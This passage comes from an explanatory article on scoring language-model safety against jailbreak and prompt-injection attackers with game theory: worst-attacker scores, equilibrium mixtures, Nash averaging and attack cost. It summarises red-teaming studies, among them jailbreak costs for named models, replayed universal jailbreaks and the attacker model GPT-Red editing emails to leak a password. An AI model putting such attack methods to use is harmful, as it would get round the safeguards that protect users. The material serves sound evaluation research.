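of requests, which is slightly more than the 90 percent that A1 manages alone. For M4 the figure is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for any single method. M4's large lead under the worst-attacker score shrinks to about five points.

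Independence is an assumption that a tester cannot check from the payoff table. If all three methods break the same half of the requests, M4's rate stays at 50 percent. If the sets of requests they break overlap as little as possible, it reaches 100 percent. To calculate the score for the worst attack on each input, a tester must record which requests each attacker broke as well as how many.

This does not contradict the linearity argument. A mixture assigns each attempt to one method, while an attacker who works through a list gets three tries at the same request. If the evaluator adds "A1, then A2, then A3" to the table as a fourth attacker with three times the budget, its success rate against M1 or M4 becomes that model's worst-attacker score. Pooling also raised the score in the human contest run by Nasr and colleagues. On 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted,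 the program succeeded in 69 percent and the best participant who tried them all in 75 percent. For every scenario, at least one participant succeeded. The worst-attacker score is therefore 75 percent if "the attacker" is one person and 100 percent if it is the whole crowd.

Researchers on image recognition worked through the same distinction some years earlier. Their attackers make small changes to a picture so that a classifier mislabels it, and the changes come in different kinds, such as a faint alteration of every pixel, a stronger alteration of a few pixels, or a slight rotation. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, defined two error rates for a classifier f facing sets of permitted changes S₁ to Sₙ:

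R_avg = (1/n) Σᵢ R(f; Sᵢ)

R_max = R(f; S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ)

R(f; S) is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong under at least one change in S. R_avg averages this over the kinds of change, while R_max lets the attacker pick the worst kind for each image, so R_max is never lower than R_avg. Tramèr and Boneh consider R_max the more natural measure for security.

They also proved that robustness to one kind of change can rule out robustness to another. In a simple two-class task, no classifier can bring R_avg for faint and concentrated changes below one half, the score it would get by always giving the same answer. The conflict was less severe in real networks, where training against several kinds of attack usually lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with training against each one separately. An attacker who combined faint noise with a small rotation could do better than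 one who had to choose between them, so even R_max was not always the worst case.

Later work improved on these results without removing the trade-off. Maini, Wong and Kolter (*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, 2020) trained classifiers against an attacker that could switch between three kinds of change at every step of its search. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their network labelled 47.0 percent of images correctly under the worst change for each image, up from 40.6 percent for earlier methods. Jiang and Singh (*RAMP*, 2024) further trained networks already robust to one kind of change, and reached 53.3 percent on CIFAR-10 but only 29.1 percent on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection. They also note that training on the worst change for each image tends to lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, while training on an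 average of the changes preserves that accuracy better but protects less well. Developers therefore have to choose between average and worst case both when they train a model and when they score it.

### When every model can be broken

The main objection to the worst-attacker score is that it saturates. A model that every attacker beats 90 percent of the time gets the same score as M1, which resists two attackers out of three. A chess program that plays superbly but always loses to one odd sequence of moves is as exploitable as a program that resigns on its first turn. As attackers improve, more models score near 100 percent, where the score can no longer rank them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 100 percent undefended and 99 percent with Spotlighting.

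Timbers and colleagues measured a case of this in Leduc poker. They compared a player that always folded with one whose strategy came from seven rounds of an algorithm that gradually approaches an equilibrium. Their exact exploitabilities were 1 and 1.01, so the second player was marginally worse by that measure. But the trained attacker took longer to learn how to beat the second player, a difference visible in the learning curve but not in the final score.

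The usual reply to this objection is to measure the effort needed to break a model. Computer security calls this effort the work factor, and *Risk Under Pressure* applies the idea to language models by counting the computing operations an attack needs, on average, before half of the attempts have succeeded. An iterative attack called PAIR eventually succeeded on 97 to 99 percent of requests against three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, but reaching 50 percent took 15.5 trillion operations for the smallest model and 38.9 trillion for the largest. Part of that gap reflects model size rather than resistance, because the count includes running the target, and a larger model takes more computation to run even if the attack succeeds after the same number of tries.

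When robustness is measured by the compute an attack needs, the worst attacker is the one that needs the least. This can change what counts as an improvement. *Risk Under Pressure* compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. Of the three attacks tested, the one that needed the least compute applies ready-made templates. It needed 21.2 trillion operations against the original and 24.5 trillion against the retrained version, an increase of only about 16 percent. Another attack, which needs far more compute, never reached 50 percent success against the original but did against the retrained version.

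*TRACE* (2026) uses a simpler formula, which calculates the expected cost of one success by dividing the average amount spent per request by the attack success rate. It then divides this cost by the cost for the undefended model, so a defence that doubles the attacker's expense scores 2. In the running example, this formula can reverse the minimax choice. Suppose an attempt by A1 costs $10 and an attempt by A2 or A3 costs $1. The cheapest way to break M1 is with A3, at 1 / 0.2 = $5 per success, compared with $11.11 for A1. The cheapest way to break M4 is with A2 or A3, at $2 per success. M1 therefore costs more than twice as much to break as M4, even though its worst-attacker score is worse.

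The AI Security Leaderboard by Timm and colleagues estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for real models, defined as an attack that works on more than 75 percent of harmful requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Its testers assembled 1,000 candidate attacks at random from known techniques. In July 2026, they estimated that finding one universal jailbreak this way cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that the cost differed more than a hundredfold between the cheapest and most expensive models to jailbreak.

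Experts needed far fewer candidates than random search. Of 500 they assembled by hand, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, or one for every 1.3 and 2.2 candidates, compared with about 16 and 56 for random search. So $58 and $278 are upper limits on what a skilled attacker would have to spend on testing, though this leaves out the value of the expert's time. For the two models that held up, the published figures are minimum costs only for someone who uses the same random search. The testers excluded attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which were so effective in the study by Nasr and colleagues.

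The unit used to measure attackers' effort matters as much as the choice of attackers. The search program used by Nasr and colleagues needed a median of 13 queries to break undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard, counting only the scenarios it broke. By this measure, PIGuard more than tripled the effort needed, and Spotlighting barely changed it. But Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing people and programs by queries, because a program writes far more prompts than a person, and faster. *Fair ASR* (2026) objects to computing operations as a common unit, since they lump together resources with different practical limits, and outsiders generally can't count them for a closed model. It instead compares attacks by the number of calls to the target.

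Researchers also disagree about whether cost should count at all. *Risk Under Pressure* argues that a defender should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic opponents, not impossible. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power, and hold that a defence is not truly secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. Each position suits a different kind of harm. A price of $278 for a jailbreak will deter a thief who expects to gain $100, but would hardly deter someone planning a mass-casualty attack.

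The price also falls when attackers share what they find. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attacks word for word. The attacks worked again in 67 percent of trials against the same model and in 12 percent against the other two models. If the first attacker spends $278 on a universal jailbreak and posts it on a forum where 1,000 people use it, the cost is about 28 cents per user.

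## How is an equilibrium mixture of attackers found, and what does it measure?

An evaluator can read a model's worst-attacker score from a single row of the payoff table. The equilibrium score requires the whole table, because the attackers' mixture depends on how every model performed. An evaluator can find this mixture with empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA), which means building a game from simulated or measured results and then solving it like any other game. Computer scientists developed this approach in the early 2000s to study automated pricing and bidding.

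In an example from Wellman and colleagues, three bidders compete in an auction for three items, sold one after another. Each bidder offers a fixed 30, 50 or 70 percent of what the next item would be worth to them. Wellman and colleagues simulated every distinct combination of these percentages 10,000 times and used the average profits as the payoffs of a game. In its only equilibrium, all three bidders offer 30 percent.

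### Building and solving the game

A safety tester first chooses the models and the attackers. The tester then runs every attacker against every model, with the same harmful requests, judge and budget, and enters each success rate in the table. The running example has 12 pairings, so 100 attempts at each would make 1,200 in all. Finally, the tester finds the two equilibrium mixtures. In a zero-sum game, the tester can do this with a linear program, which maximises or minimises a weighted sum while keeping other weighted sums within limits. Standard software solves large linear programs quickly.

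The attackers look for the shares q(a) that guarantee them the highest success rate v, whichever model the defender deploys:

maximise v

subject to Σₐ q(a) L(m, a) ≥ v for every model m

with Σₐ q(a) = 1 and every q(a) ≥ 0

The defender looks for the shares p(m) that hold every attacker to the lowest success rate w:

minimise w

subject to Σₘ p(m) L(m, a) ≤ w for every attacker a

with Σₘ p(m) = 1 and every p(m) ≥ 0

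The best v always equals the best w, and this number is the value of the game.

The running example is small enough to solve by hand. Writing q₁, q₂ and q₃ for the shares of A1, A2 and A3, the attackers' constraints are:

M1: 0.9q₁ + 0.1q₂ + 0.2q₃ ≥ v

M2: 0.2q₁ + 0.9q₂ + 0.1q₃ ≥ v

M3: 0.1q₁ + 0.2q₂ + 0.9q₃ ≥ v

M4: 0.5 ≥ v

Adding the first three lines gives 1.2(q₁ + q₂ + q₃) ≥ 3v. The shares add up to 1, so v cannot exceed 0.4. Equal shares of one third give exactly 0.4 on all three lines, and no other mixture does. For the defender, adding the three constraints gives w ≥ 0.4 + 0.1p₄, where p₄ is the share of M4. Any use of M4 raises the attackers' success rate, so the defender does best by using M1, M2 and M3 equally. The value is therefore 0.4.

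*Game of Phones* (2026) applies the same steps to language models that play phone scammers and "baiters", who pose as victims to waste a scammer's time. A linear program computes the equilibrium mixtures from the payoffs in simulated conversations. The value of the game is the scammer's expected payoff per turn when both sides play as well as they can. The study then compares the tactics the models used with the equilibrium mixtures to see how well the models had learned to play.

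A tester does not always have to fill in the whole table. Wellman and colleagues point out that, to confirm that a pair of mixtures is an equilibrium, a tester needs only the results of the mixtures themselves and of each possible switch by one side. If a tester adds an attacker A4 to the running example, its results against M1, M2 and M3 are enough to check whether the old mixtures are still an equilibrium, so the tester can skip running A4 against M4. The check covers only attackers that someone has thought to include.

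### What the score can say about a model

Let E(m) be the equilibrium score of model m and v the value of the game. Then

v ≤ E(m) ≤ maxₐ L(m, a)

The upper limit holds for any mixture of attackers, since an average can't exceed its largest entry. The lower limit holds because the constraint in the attackers' program requires a mixture against which every model in the table scores at least the value.

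Every model in the defender's mixture also has the same score. If the defender uses the shares p*(m), the success rate is Σₘ p*(m) E(m), which equals v at equilibrium. No E(m) is below v, so this average can equal v only if E(m) = v for every model with a positive share. M1, M2 and M3 therefore tie at 0.4, and they would still tie if their rows were much less alike, provided the defender still used all three. The score separates models only when some of them are outside the mixture, so it gives a coarse ranking.

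The equilibrium score is also an average score under one particular prior. For any prior over attackers, some model has the lowest average, as M3 did with 0.20 under the 70-20-10 mix. The attackers' equilibrium mixture is the prior that makes this lowest average as high as possible, which statisticians call the least favourable prior. With equal thirds, even the best model in the running example scores 0.4. An evaluator without evidence about the mix could use the least favourable prior as a cautious default, but it is a poor forecast unless attackers actually choose that way.

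### Copies of the same attack

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* proposed Nash averaging, its name for the equilibrium score, mainly because redundant tests can distort a plain average. In one example, three agents average 86, 85 and 84 points on three tasks. Adding a slight variant of the third task changes their averages to 84, 85 and 88. This moves the last agent to first place, although the variant provides no new information about the agents.

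Nash averaging treats the evaluation as a game in which one player picks agents and the other picks the tasks those agents will find hardest. In a safety test, the agents are models and the tasks are attackers. If the game has several equilibria, the method uses the one with the highest entropy, −Σ q ln q, which spreads the weight most evenly.

Suppose a tester adds two exact copies of A2 to the running example, perhaps because three teams submitted the same prompt under different names. The average score now weights five columns equally:

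| Model | Average with three attackers | Average with two extra copies of A2 | Equilibrium score in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| M2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| M3 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| M4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

M2 falls to last place in the averages because it is the model that A2 breaks most often. The equilibrium scores stay the same because the copies give the attackers no new method. A2 still gets a third of the attempts in total, and the maximum-entropy rule splits this into a ninth for each copy. Adding a weak attacker doesn't change the equilibrium scores either. A fourth attacker that succeeded 5 percent of the time against every model would lower M1's average from 0.40 to about 0.31, but it would get no attempts at equilibrium. A developer therefore can't improve a model's equilibrium score by padding the test with attacks that hardly ever work.

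An evaluator can also reduce the effect of copies without assuming an opponent. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) tests density weighting, which gives a benchmark less weight when it has many close neighbours. Duplicating benchmarks moved models by an average of 5.9 places in the ranking under plain averaging and 0.6 under density weighting.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* also applies its method to real data from the Arcade Learning Environment, a set of Atari video games for testing game-playing programs. The table covered 54 games and 20 agents, including a human player and one that moved at random. The researchers rescaled the results in each game to a scale of 0 to 1, then found the equilibrium between agents and games. The human tied for first place with the best programs. They concluded that programs had seemed better than people because the collection contained many games that suited programs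 and few that tested specifically human skills. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of a slightly larger set, so the tie applies only to the programs of 2018.

### When several mixtures are optimal

The running example has only one equilibrium mixture of attackers, but a small change can create many. Suppose the tester adds a baseline model, M0, that refuses every request, so every attacker's success rate against it is 0. The defender can always deploy M0, so the value of the game is 0 and every mixture of attackers is an equilibrium mixture. M1 can then score anything from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on which mixture the tester picks.

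The maximum-entropy rule selects the mixture that weights all columns equally, so the equilibrium score is again the plain average. The two extra copies of A2 would again move M1 to 0.28 and M2 to 0.60. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, explain that this happens because the usual definition of entropy counts every copy as a separate option. If one option appears b times and another appears once, the maximum-entropy mixture gives the repeated option b/(1 + b) of the weight. They propose a different entropy that accounts for similarity between options.

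Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, choose the equilibrium differently. They calculate how much a player would lose by switching from an equilibrium to each option, and choose the equilibrium whose smallest such loss is largest. This settles the ratings of some options, and they repeat the step for the rest. The ratings are unique, and copying an option doesn't change them. In the example with M0, the method first gives M0 a score of 0, then finds the attackers' mixture that does best against the remaining models. That mixture is equal thirds, so M1, M2 and M3 return to 0.4 and M4 to 0.5.

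Sampling error causes a related problem. If every success rate in the table is within ε of the truth, the estimated value is also within ε, and *Re-evaluating Evaluation* proves that neither side could gain more than 2ε by abandoning its estimated mixture. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) gives similar bounds for games that aren't zero-sum and for solvers that stop slightly short of the exact answer. With 100 attempts in a cell, a measured rate of 0.5 has a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.1, which is as large as M4's deficit in the running example.

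These bounds limit what the players could gain by switching, but the mixtures themselves can still change. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* describes three agents that beat one another in a circle, where some also have a small extra advantage. When this advantage passes a threshold, the equilibrium jumps from an even mixture of the first and third agents to the first agent alone, and the second agent's score drops from the equivalent of an even chance of winning to about 18 percent. A tiny measurement error near the threshold could cause the same changes.

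*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) avoids such jumps by adding a penalty to the game. The paper is about rating AI models from people's preferences, but the mathematics also applies to success rates. With a suitable penalty, such as one on the squares of the shares, the game has only one equilibrium, which moves at most in proportion to the error in the table. However, a penalty on squares favours equal shares for all columns, so copies of an attack affect the result again. An evaluator who uses this penalty should remove obvious duplicates first.

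### A score that depends on rival models

The strongest objection to the equilibrium score is that a model's safety rating depends on which other models are in the table. Suppose M3's developer withdraws it and the evaluator deletes its row. M3 resisted both A1 and A2 well, so the attackers can now concentrate on them. The defender's best choice becomes M4 alone, and the value rises from 0.4 to 0.5. One equilibrium mixture for the attackers is 55 percent A1 and 45 percent A2. Against this mixture, M4 scores 0.5, M2 scores 0.515 and M1 scores 0.54.

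M4 has moved from last place to first, although nobody has changed it or run a new test. The size of its lead depends on how the evaluator chooses among the equilibria:

| Rule | Shares of A1, A2 and A3 | M1 | M2 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full table, with M3 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| M3 deleted, maximum entropy | 0.491, 0.439, 0.070 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| M3 deleted, deviation ratings | 0.533, 0.467, 0 | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0.500 |

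Under the maximum-entropy rule, M4 only ties for first, but that still closes the whole gap. Removing M3 changes neither the plain average nor the worst-attacker score of M1, M2 or M4.

This makes the score a poor basis for a legal pass mark, since a model could pass one month and fail the next because a competitor released or withdrew a product. Developers could also manipulate the rankings. If the table contained only M1, M2 and M4, the developer of M1 could move it above M4 by submitting M3, which fails against A3 90 percent of the time, even if nobody ever used M3. Invariance to copies does not prevent this, because M3 is not a copy of another model.

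*Re-evaluating Evaluation* acknowledges this dependence and warns that the method is only as good as its data, because the agents determine which tasks matter and vice versa. The method also can't distinguish two tasks if the agents in the table perform equally on both. According to the paper, it should work best with a diverse set of agents. Such a set would make one withdrawal less likely to change the ranking, but it can't rule this out.

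An alternative is to score a group of models instead of a single one. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) argue in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that individual performance means little in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where beating one opponent entails losing to another. They instead compare two populations of agents by solving the game between them and taking its value, which they call relative population performance. The value is the same at every equilibrium, and adding an agent to a population never worsens that population's result. If agents can be ranked on a single scale of skill, and the better agent always has the advantage, the measure just compares the best agent in each population.

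Their definition is for games in which both populations consist of the same kind of agent, but the calculation also works for models against attackers. With A1, A2 and A3 on the other side, the results in the running example are:

| Models available to the defender | Attack success rate at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| M1 | 0.900 |
| M1 and M2 | 0.527 |
| M4 | 0.500 |
| M1, M2 and M4 | 0.500 |
| M1, M2 and M3 | 0.400 |
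| All four | 0.400 |

On this measure, withdrawing M3 makes the available models easier to attack as a group, by 10 percentage points, and M4 itself is no better than before. But a buyer who can deploy only one model learns little from a group's score. A group can also score well for a trivial reason, since any group that includes M0 gets a perfect 0. Balduzzi and colleagues note the equivalent problem in games where a player can always force a tie, which makes the equilibrium trivial however complex the rest of the game may be. An evaluator should therefore include only models that reach some level of usefulness in the table.

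### When a few attacks decide the result

An equilibrium mixture can give no weight to most of the tests. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* applied Nash averaging to eight agents on 54 Atari games. Only four games received any weight: Assault (36 percent), Boxing (29), Breakout (26) and Venture (9). Four agents tied for first. Adding a human and a random player changed three of the four games with weight, and the human replaced one of the agents at the top.

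A more troubling case comes from AgentBench, a test of 25 language models on eight kinds of task. GPT-4 came first on every task except web shopping. Nash averaging gave web shopping 86.5 percent of the weight and household tasks the rest, so GPT-4 tied with the much weaker GPT-3.5-turbo.

The researchers also object that an evaluator can't make an important task count for more. Listing the task twice doesn't help, because copies don't change the result, and the method has no other way to set importance. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* concedes that Nash averaging takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to prefer different weights.

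Their alternative treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents. Under a rule called maximal lotteries, the evaluator counts how many more tasks favour one agent than the other in each pair, then solves a game between agents with these margins as payoffs. An agent that wins every pairwise comparison comes first outright. GPT-4 won every comparison in AgentBench, and the agent Rainbow did in both versions of the Atari data. The evaluator can weight some tasks more than others, and scores on different tasks don't need a common unit.

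In the running example, A1 ranks the models from most to least robust as M3, M2, M4, M1. A2 ranks them M1, M3, M4, M2, and A3 ranks them M2, M1, M4, M3. M1 beats M3, M3 beats M2 and M2 beats M1, each by two votes to one, while M4 loses to all three. The rule therefore puts M1, M2 and M3 in joint first place and M4 last. Without M3, M2 wins outright and M4 still loses to both other models, so M4 no longer moves to the top.

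However, voting has two serious drawbacks for security. It ignores how large the differences in success rate are, so M1 beats M4 by two votes to one even though A1 succeeds 90 percent of the time against M1, and would still do so if A1 always succeeded. The result also depends again on how many copies of an attack are included. With two extra copies of A2, three of the five voters have the same ranking, and M1 wins outright because that ranking puts it first.

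Marris and colleagues argue that ratings should be invariant to copies because anyone can submit prompts to a public leaderboard as often as they like. Liu and colleagues add that developers train models to do well on whatever the leaderboard measures. In their simulations, each new model was selected for the largest improvement in its Elo rating, a score from chess that reflects average performance against other players. The models increasingly specialised in the skills that the prompts over-represented. Under equilibrium ratings, they kept a wider range of skills. By the same logic, a developer who trains against the average of a red-teaming suite has most to gain from fixing whichever attack appears most often.

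Marris and colleagues agree that scoring language models only on their hardest tasks is unsatisfying. They replace the game between models and tasks with a three-player game, in which two players pick models and the third picks a task that separates them. On LiveBench, a test with 18 tasks, four models tied for first place, one each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each was strong on different tasks, and Marris and colleagues think a tie is the right answer unless the evaluator makes further assumptions about which tasks matter.

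The objection to hard tasks is weaker in security because attackers look for methods that work, whereas nobody chooses Atari games to make a program fail. A mixture concentrated on four of 54 attacks could therefore be a reasonable prediction of what skilled attackers would do. It would still be a bad prediction for people who reuse old prompts, and an evaluator who relies on it should report which attacks received weight.

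The lack of weights is also easier to fix for attacks than for Atari games, because an evaluator can change the payoffs. If a success by A3 does ten times the usual damage, as in the earlier case, the evaluator can multiply A3's column by ten, which gives 2 for M1, 1 for M2, 9 for M3 and 5 for M4. A3 is then the most damaging attacker against every model, so the attackers use only A3 and M2 has the best score. This change is drastic, because A1 and A2 no longer affect the result at all. The calculation also assumes that attackers want to do as much damage as possible, which is not true of someone who only wants to show that a jailbreak works.

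## Do AI attacks and defences beat each other in circles?

If every attacker succeeds less often against model A than against model B, then A has the lower average for any mix of attackers. Its equilibrium score is also lower, because that score is one such average. Its worst-attacker score is lower too, because the attacker that does best against A does even better against B. The three definitions can therefore rank two models differently only if some attackers succeed more often against one model and some succeed more often against the other.

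The running example is full of such reversals, but a single new attacker can make them irrelevant. Suppose a tester adds A4, which succeeds 95 percent of the time against M1, M2 and M3 and 60 percent against M4:

| Table | Model | Average score | Worst-attacker score | Equilibrium score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without A4 | M1, M2, M3 | 0.400 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Without A4 | M4 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
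| With A4 | M1, M2, M3 | 0.538 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| With A4 | M4 | 0.525 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A4 has a higher success rate than the other attackers against every model, so attackers use only A4 at equilibrium. Every equilibrium score then equals the worst-attacker score, and the evaluator can skip the equilibrium calculation. If A4 is removed, every equilibrium score equals the plain average. How much the choice of definition matters in practice depends on which case real attacks resemble.

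A4 dominates the other attackers against the models in the table, but adding a model could change that. As Balduzzi and colleagues point out, a player that seems dominated may belong to a circle the tester has only partly observed. Suppose a developer trains M5, which A4 breaks 10 percent of the time and each other attacker breaks 70 percent of the time. The defender would switch to M5, the attackers to A1, the defender to M3, the attackers to A4, and the defender back to M5.

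### Skill and circles

In games where both sides choose from the same set of players, such as chess programs, mathematicians can separate skill from circular relationships. Let φ(v, w) be player v's result against player w, positive for a win and negative for a loss. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every such zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part:

φ(v, w) = [f(v) − f(w)] + c(v, w)

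The rating f(v) is v's average result against all opponents. If results depended only on ratings, each player would beat everyone rated lower. The cyclic part c(v, w) is what remains of v's result against w after accounting for their ratings, and each player's gains and losses in this part cancel across all opponents.

The disc game is purely cyclic. Each player is a point (v₁, v₂) in a disc, and the result is

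φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

Each player is a point on a disc. It beats every player in the half of the disc anticlockwise from it and loses to every player in the other half. Three players spaced evenly around the edge therefore beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Moving away from the centre makes a player's wins and losses bigger by the same amount, so practice can't make any player better overall.

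Elo ratings keep only the transitive part. They predict the probability that i beats j from the difference between two ratings:

p_ij = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

Ratings can reproduce a set of win probabilities exactly only if every three players i, j and k satisfy

log(p_ij / p_ji) + log(p_jk / p_kj) + log(p_ki / p_ik) = 0

If i usually beats j, j usually beats k and k usually beats i, all three terms are positive, so no ratings can fit. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* tests Elo on such a circle, which earlier researchers had found among three Go programs. Two were versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using its value network and one its policy network, and the third was a program called Zen. The table gives the probability that the program named first wins:

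| Match | Observed | Elo | Elo with a cyclic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value) against AlphaGo (policy) | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| AlphaGo (policy) against Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value) | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The last column uses an extended rating that gives each player two extra numbers to describe its place in the circle. This rating predicts all three favourites correctly.

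For tables with different rows and columns, such as agents and tasks, *Re-evaluating Evaluation* gives a similar decomposition. Applied to attack success rates, it is

L(m, a) = L̄ + u(m) + t(a) + r(m, a)

where L̄ is the average of the whole table, u(m) is how much more vulnerable than average the model is, t(a) is how much more effective than average the attacker is, and r(m, a) is the remainder. In the running example without A4, t(a) is 0 for every attacker and u(m) never exceeds 0.075, but the remainder reaches 0.5. Averages account for only about 2 percent of the variation in the table, measured by squared differences.

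However, a large remainder doesn't prove there is a circle. If a strong attacker breaks two models 90 and 50 percent of the time and a weak attacker breaks them 9 and 5 percent of the time, the remainder isn't zero, yet both attackers break the first model more often.

### Why games look like spinning tops

Most games that people play seriously have both parts. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that such games are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies at that level beat one another in circles. A few strategies at the bottom lose to nearly everything. In the middle are many styles of play, each of which beats some and loses to others. Near the top, few styles remain, and results depend mostly on skill.

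The paper also proves that the circles can be very long. If each player can use its moves to send the other n bits of information while both a win and a loss are still possible, the game contains about 2ⁿ strategies that beat one another in any chosen pattern, including a single circle through all of them. In the proof, each strategy first uses its moves to send an identification number and reads its opponent's number. It then looks up which of the two is supposed to win, and both play to produce that result.

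Tic-tac-toe allows about 5.58 bits, enough for 47 such strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a circle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. But these strategies lose on purpose when the list requires it, so the theorem doesn't imply that players who are trying to win will encounter such circles.

Czarnecki and colleagues studied more ordinary strategies in nine real games. For most of the games, they generated about 1,000 programs by varying the search depth and random seed, and they included some programs designed to lose. They then sorted the programs by Nash clustering, which finds the equilibrium mixture, puts every program in that mixture into the first cluster, removes those programs and repeats the process with the rest. In rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move that loses to the other three, the first cluster would be rock, paper and scissors, and the second would be the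 fourth move. An earlier cluster never loses to a later one when each plays as a group, so the order of the clusters measures skill and their size measures circularity.

All nine games, including Connect Four and StarCraft II, had the predicted shape, with the largest clusters at middling skill. Some games designed for theorists did not, such as Blotto, where players divide limited resources between several contests. Its clusters kept growing towards the top. *JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) later found a spinning-top shape in more than 10,000 human games of Chinese chess, with mid-rated players beating each other in circles.

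A game's shape affects how programs should train. Czarnecki and colleagues tested a simple learner that keeps a group of programs and repeatedly replaces the oldest with the weakest available program that beats the group on average. With small groups, the learner cycled. Above a critical group size, which differed between games, it almost always reached the strongest program. No group was large enough in the disc game, while a group of one was enough in a purely transitive game.

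These results don't apply directly to AI safety, because they concern games in which both sides choose from the same strategies. One jailbreak can't beat another, so a circle has to alternate between models and attackers. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) reported a spinning top in a contest between attacking and defending language models, but its models are now several generations old. For a table of models and attackers, the more direct test is whether different attackers rank the models differently, and then whether those reversals form a circle.

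### Failed transfer, reversals and circles

Researchers often report that an attack developed against one model fails against another. This can happen even if models follow a simple ranking from weakest to strongest, since the second model may just be harder to break. Selection also exaggerates the effect, because researchers usually choose attacks that worked once, and some of those successes were lucky. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks against the same model, a third of the trials failed.

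A rank reversal is stronger evidence because it requires one attacker that does better against M1 than M2 and another that does the opposite. But reversals don't always produce a circle. After the tester adds A4 to the running example, A1 still does better against M1 and A3 against M3, but the defender settles on M4 and the attackers on A4.

An evaluator can check for a circle by comparing two numbers. The first is the lowest worst-attacker score of any model, which is the best the defender can guarantee with a single model. The second is the highest success rate that a single attacker can guarantee, whichever model the defender deploys. If the two are equal, there is a pair of fixed choices where neither side can gain by switching alone. If the first is higher, no such pair exists, and sides that keep switching to their best response must go round in circles. In the running example, the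 numbers are 0.5 and 0.1 without A4, and both are 0.6 with it.

### GPT-Red and its defenders

Training OpenAI's GPT-Red was partly a large experiment on this question, because attackers and defenders trained against each other. In each round, the training program picked a task, a defender and a harmful goal, such as leaking a password. GPT-Red could edit one thing that the defender would read, such as an email or a search result. It tested drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. Both models then learned from the result, with GPT-Red rewarded for achieving the goal within the rules and the defender rewarded for resisting and finishing its task. OpenAI used about as much computing power as it uses for the same kind of training on its main models.

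Wallace and colleagues saved attackers and defenders at different stages of a training run, then tested the attackers against the defenders. Later attackers were almost always better against every defender, as expected in a transitive game. If training had cycled, some early attackers should have regained their advantage over late defenders that had lost their resistance to them.

The progress depended on variety among the defenders. When GPT-Red's developers trained an attacker against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Attackers trained against a fixed defender improved mainly against that defender and did worse against others. The small groups in Czarnecki and colleagues' study had a similar problem.

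In another experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders. They then ran the attacks it had found for each defender against the other eight, and many failed. Whether this is evidence of circles depends on what counts as a single attacker, with its own column in the payoff table. If each attack text is a separate attacker, the table will probably contain many reversals. If the attacker is GPT-Red itself, with a fixed budget for inspecting each target and writing a suitable attack, the table has one column, with successes against all nine defenders. An attacker that can tailor its methods is therefore more like A4 than A1.

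OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the less successful half of GPT-Red's attacks, then tested it on the more successful half and on kinds of task left out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every test, and 89 percent in the best case. In scenarios from the 2025 prompt injection contest, GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new OpenAI model from GPT-5.3 onwards, to under 4 percent for GPT-5.6. Once a person had corrected one grading error, the results showed that none of the human attacks from that contest had worked on GPT-5.6. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 percent of attacks that fake the model's own chain of thought, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 percent.

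GPT-5.6 does better than its predecessors on all these tests, which again suggests steady progress. But the models come from one developer, and GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might find weaknesses that the older models don't share.

### Does a more capable attacker win everywhere?

If attacks form a ranking, a single rating for each side should predict success. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 600 pairs of language models. They removed the safety training from 22 models and used them as attackers against 29 targets. Each attacker used up to four methods, and its score against a target was the success rate of its best one. They used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, as its rating.

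More capable models were better attackers, and most were also harder to break. The typical relationship was

logit(success rate) = 1.73 δ − 0.79

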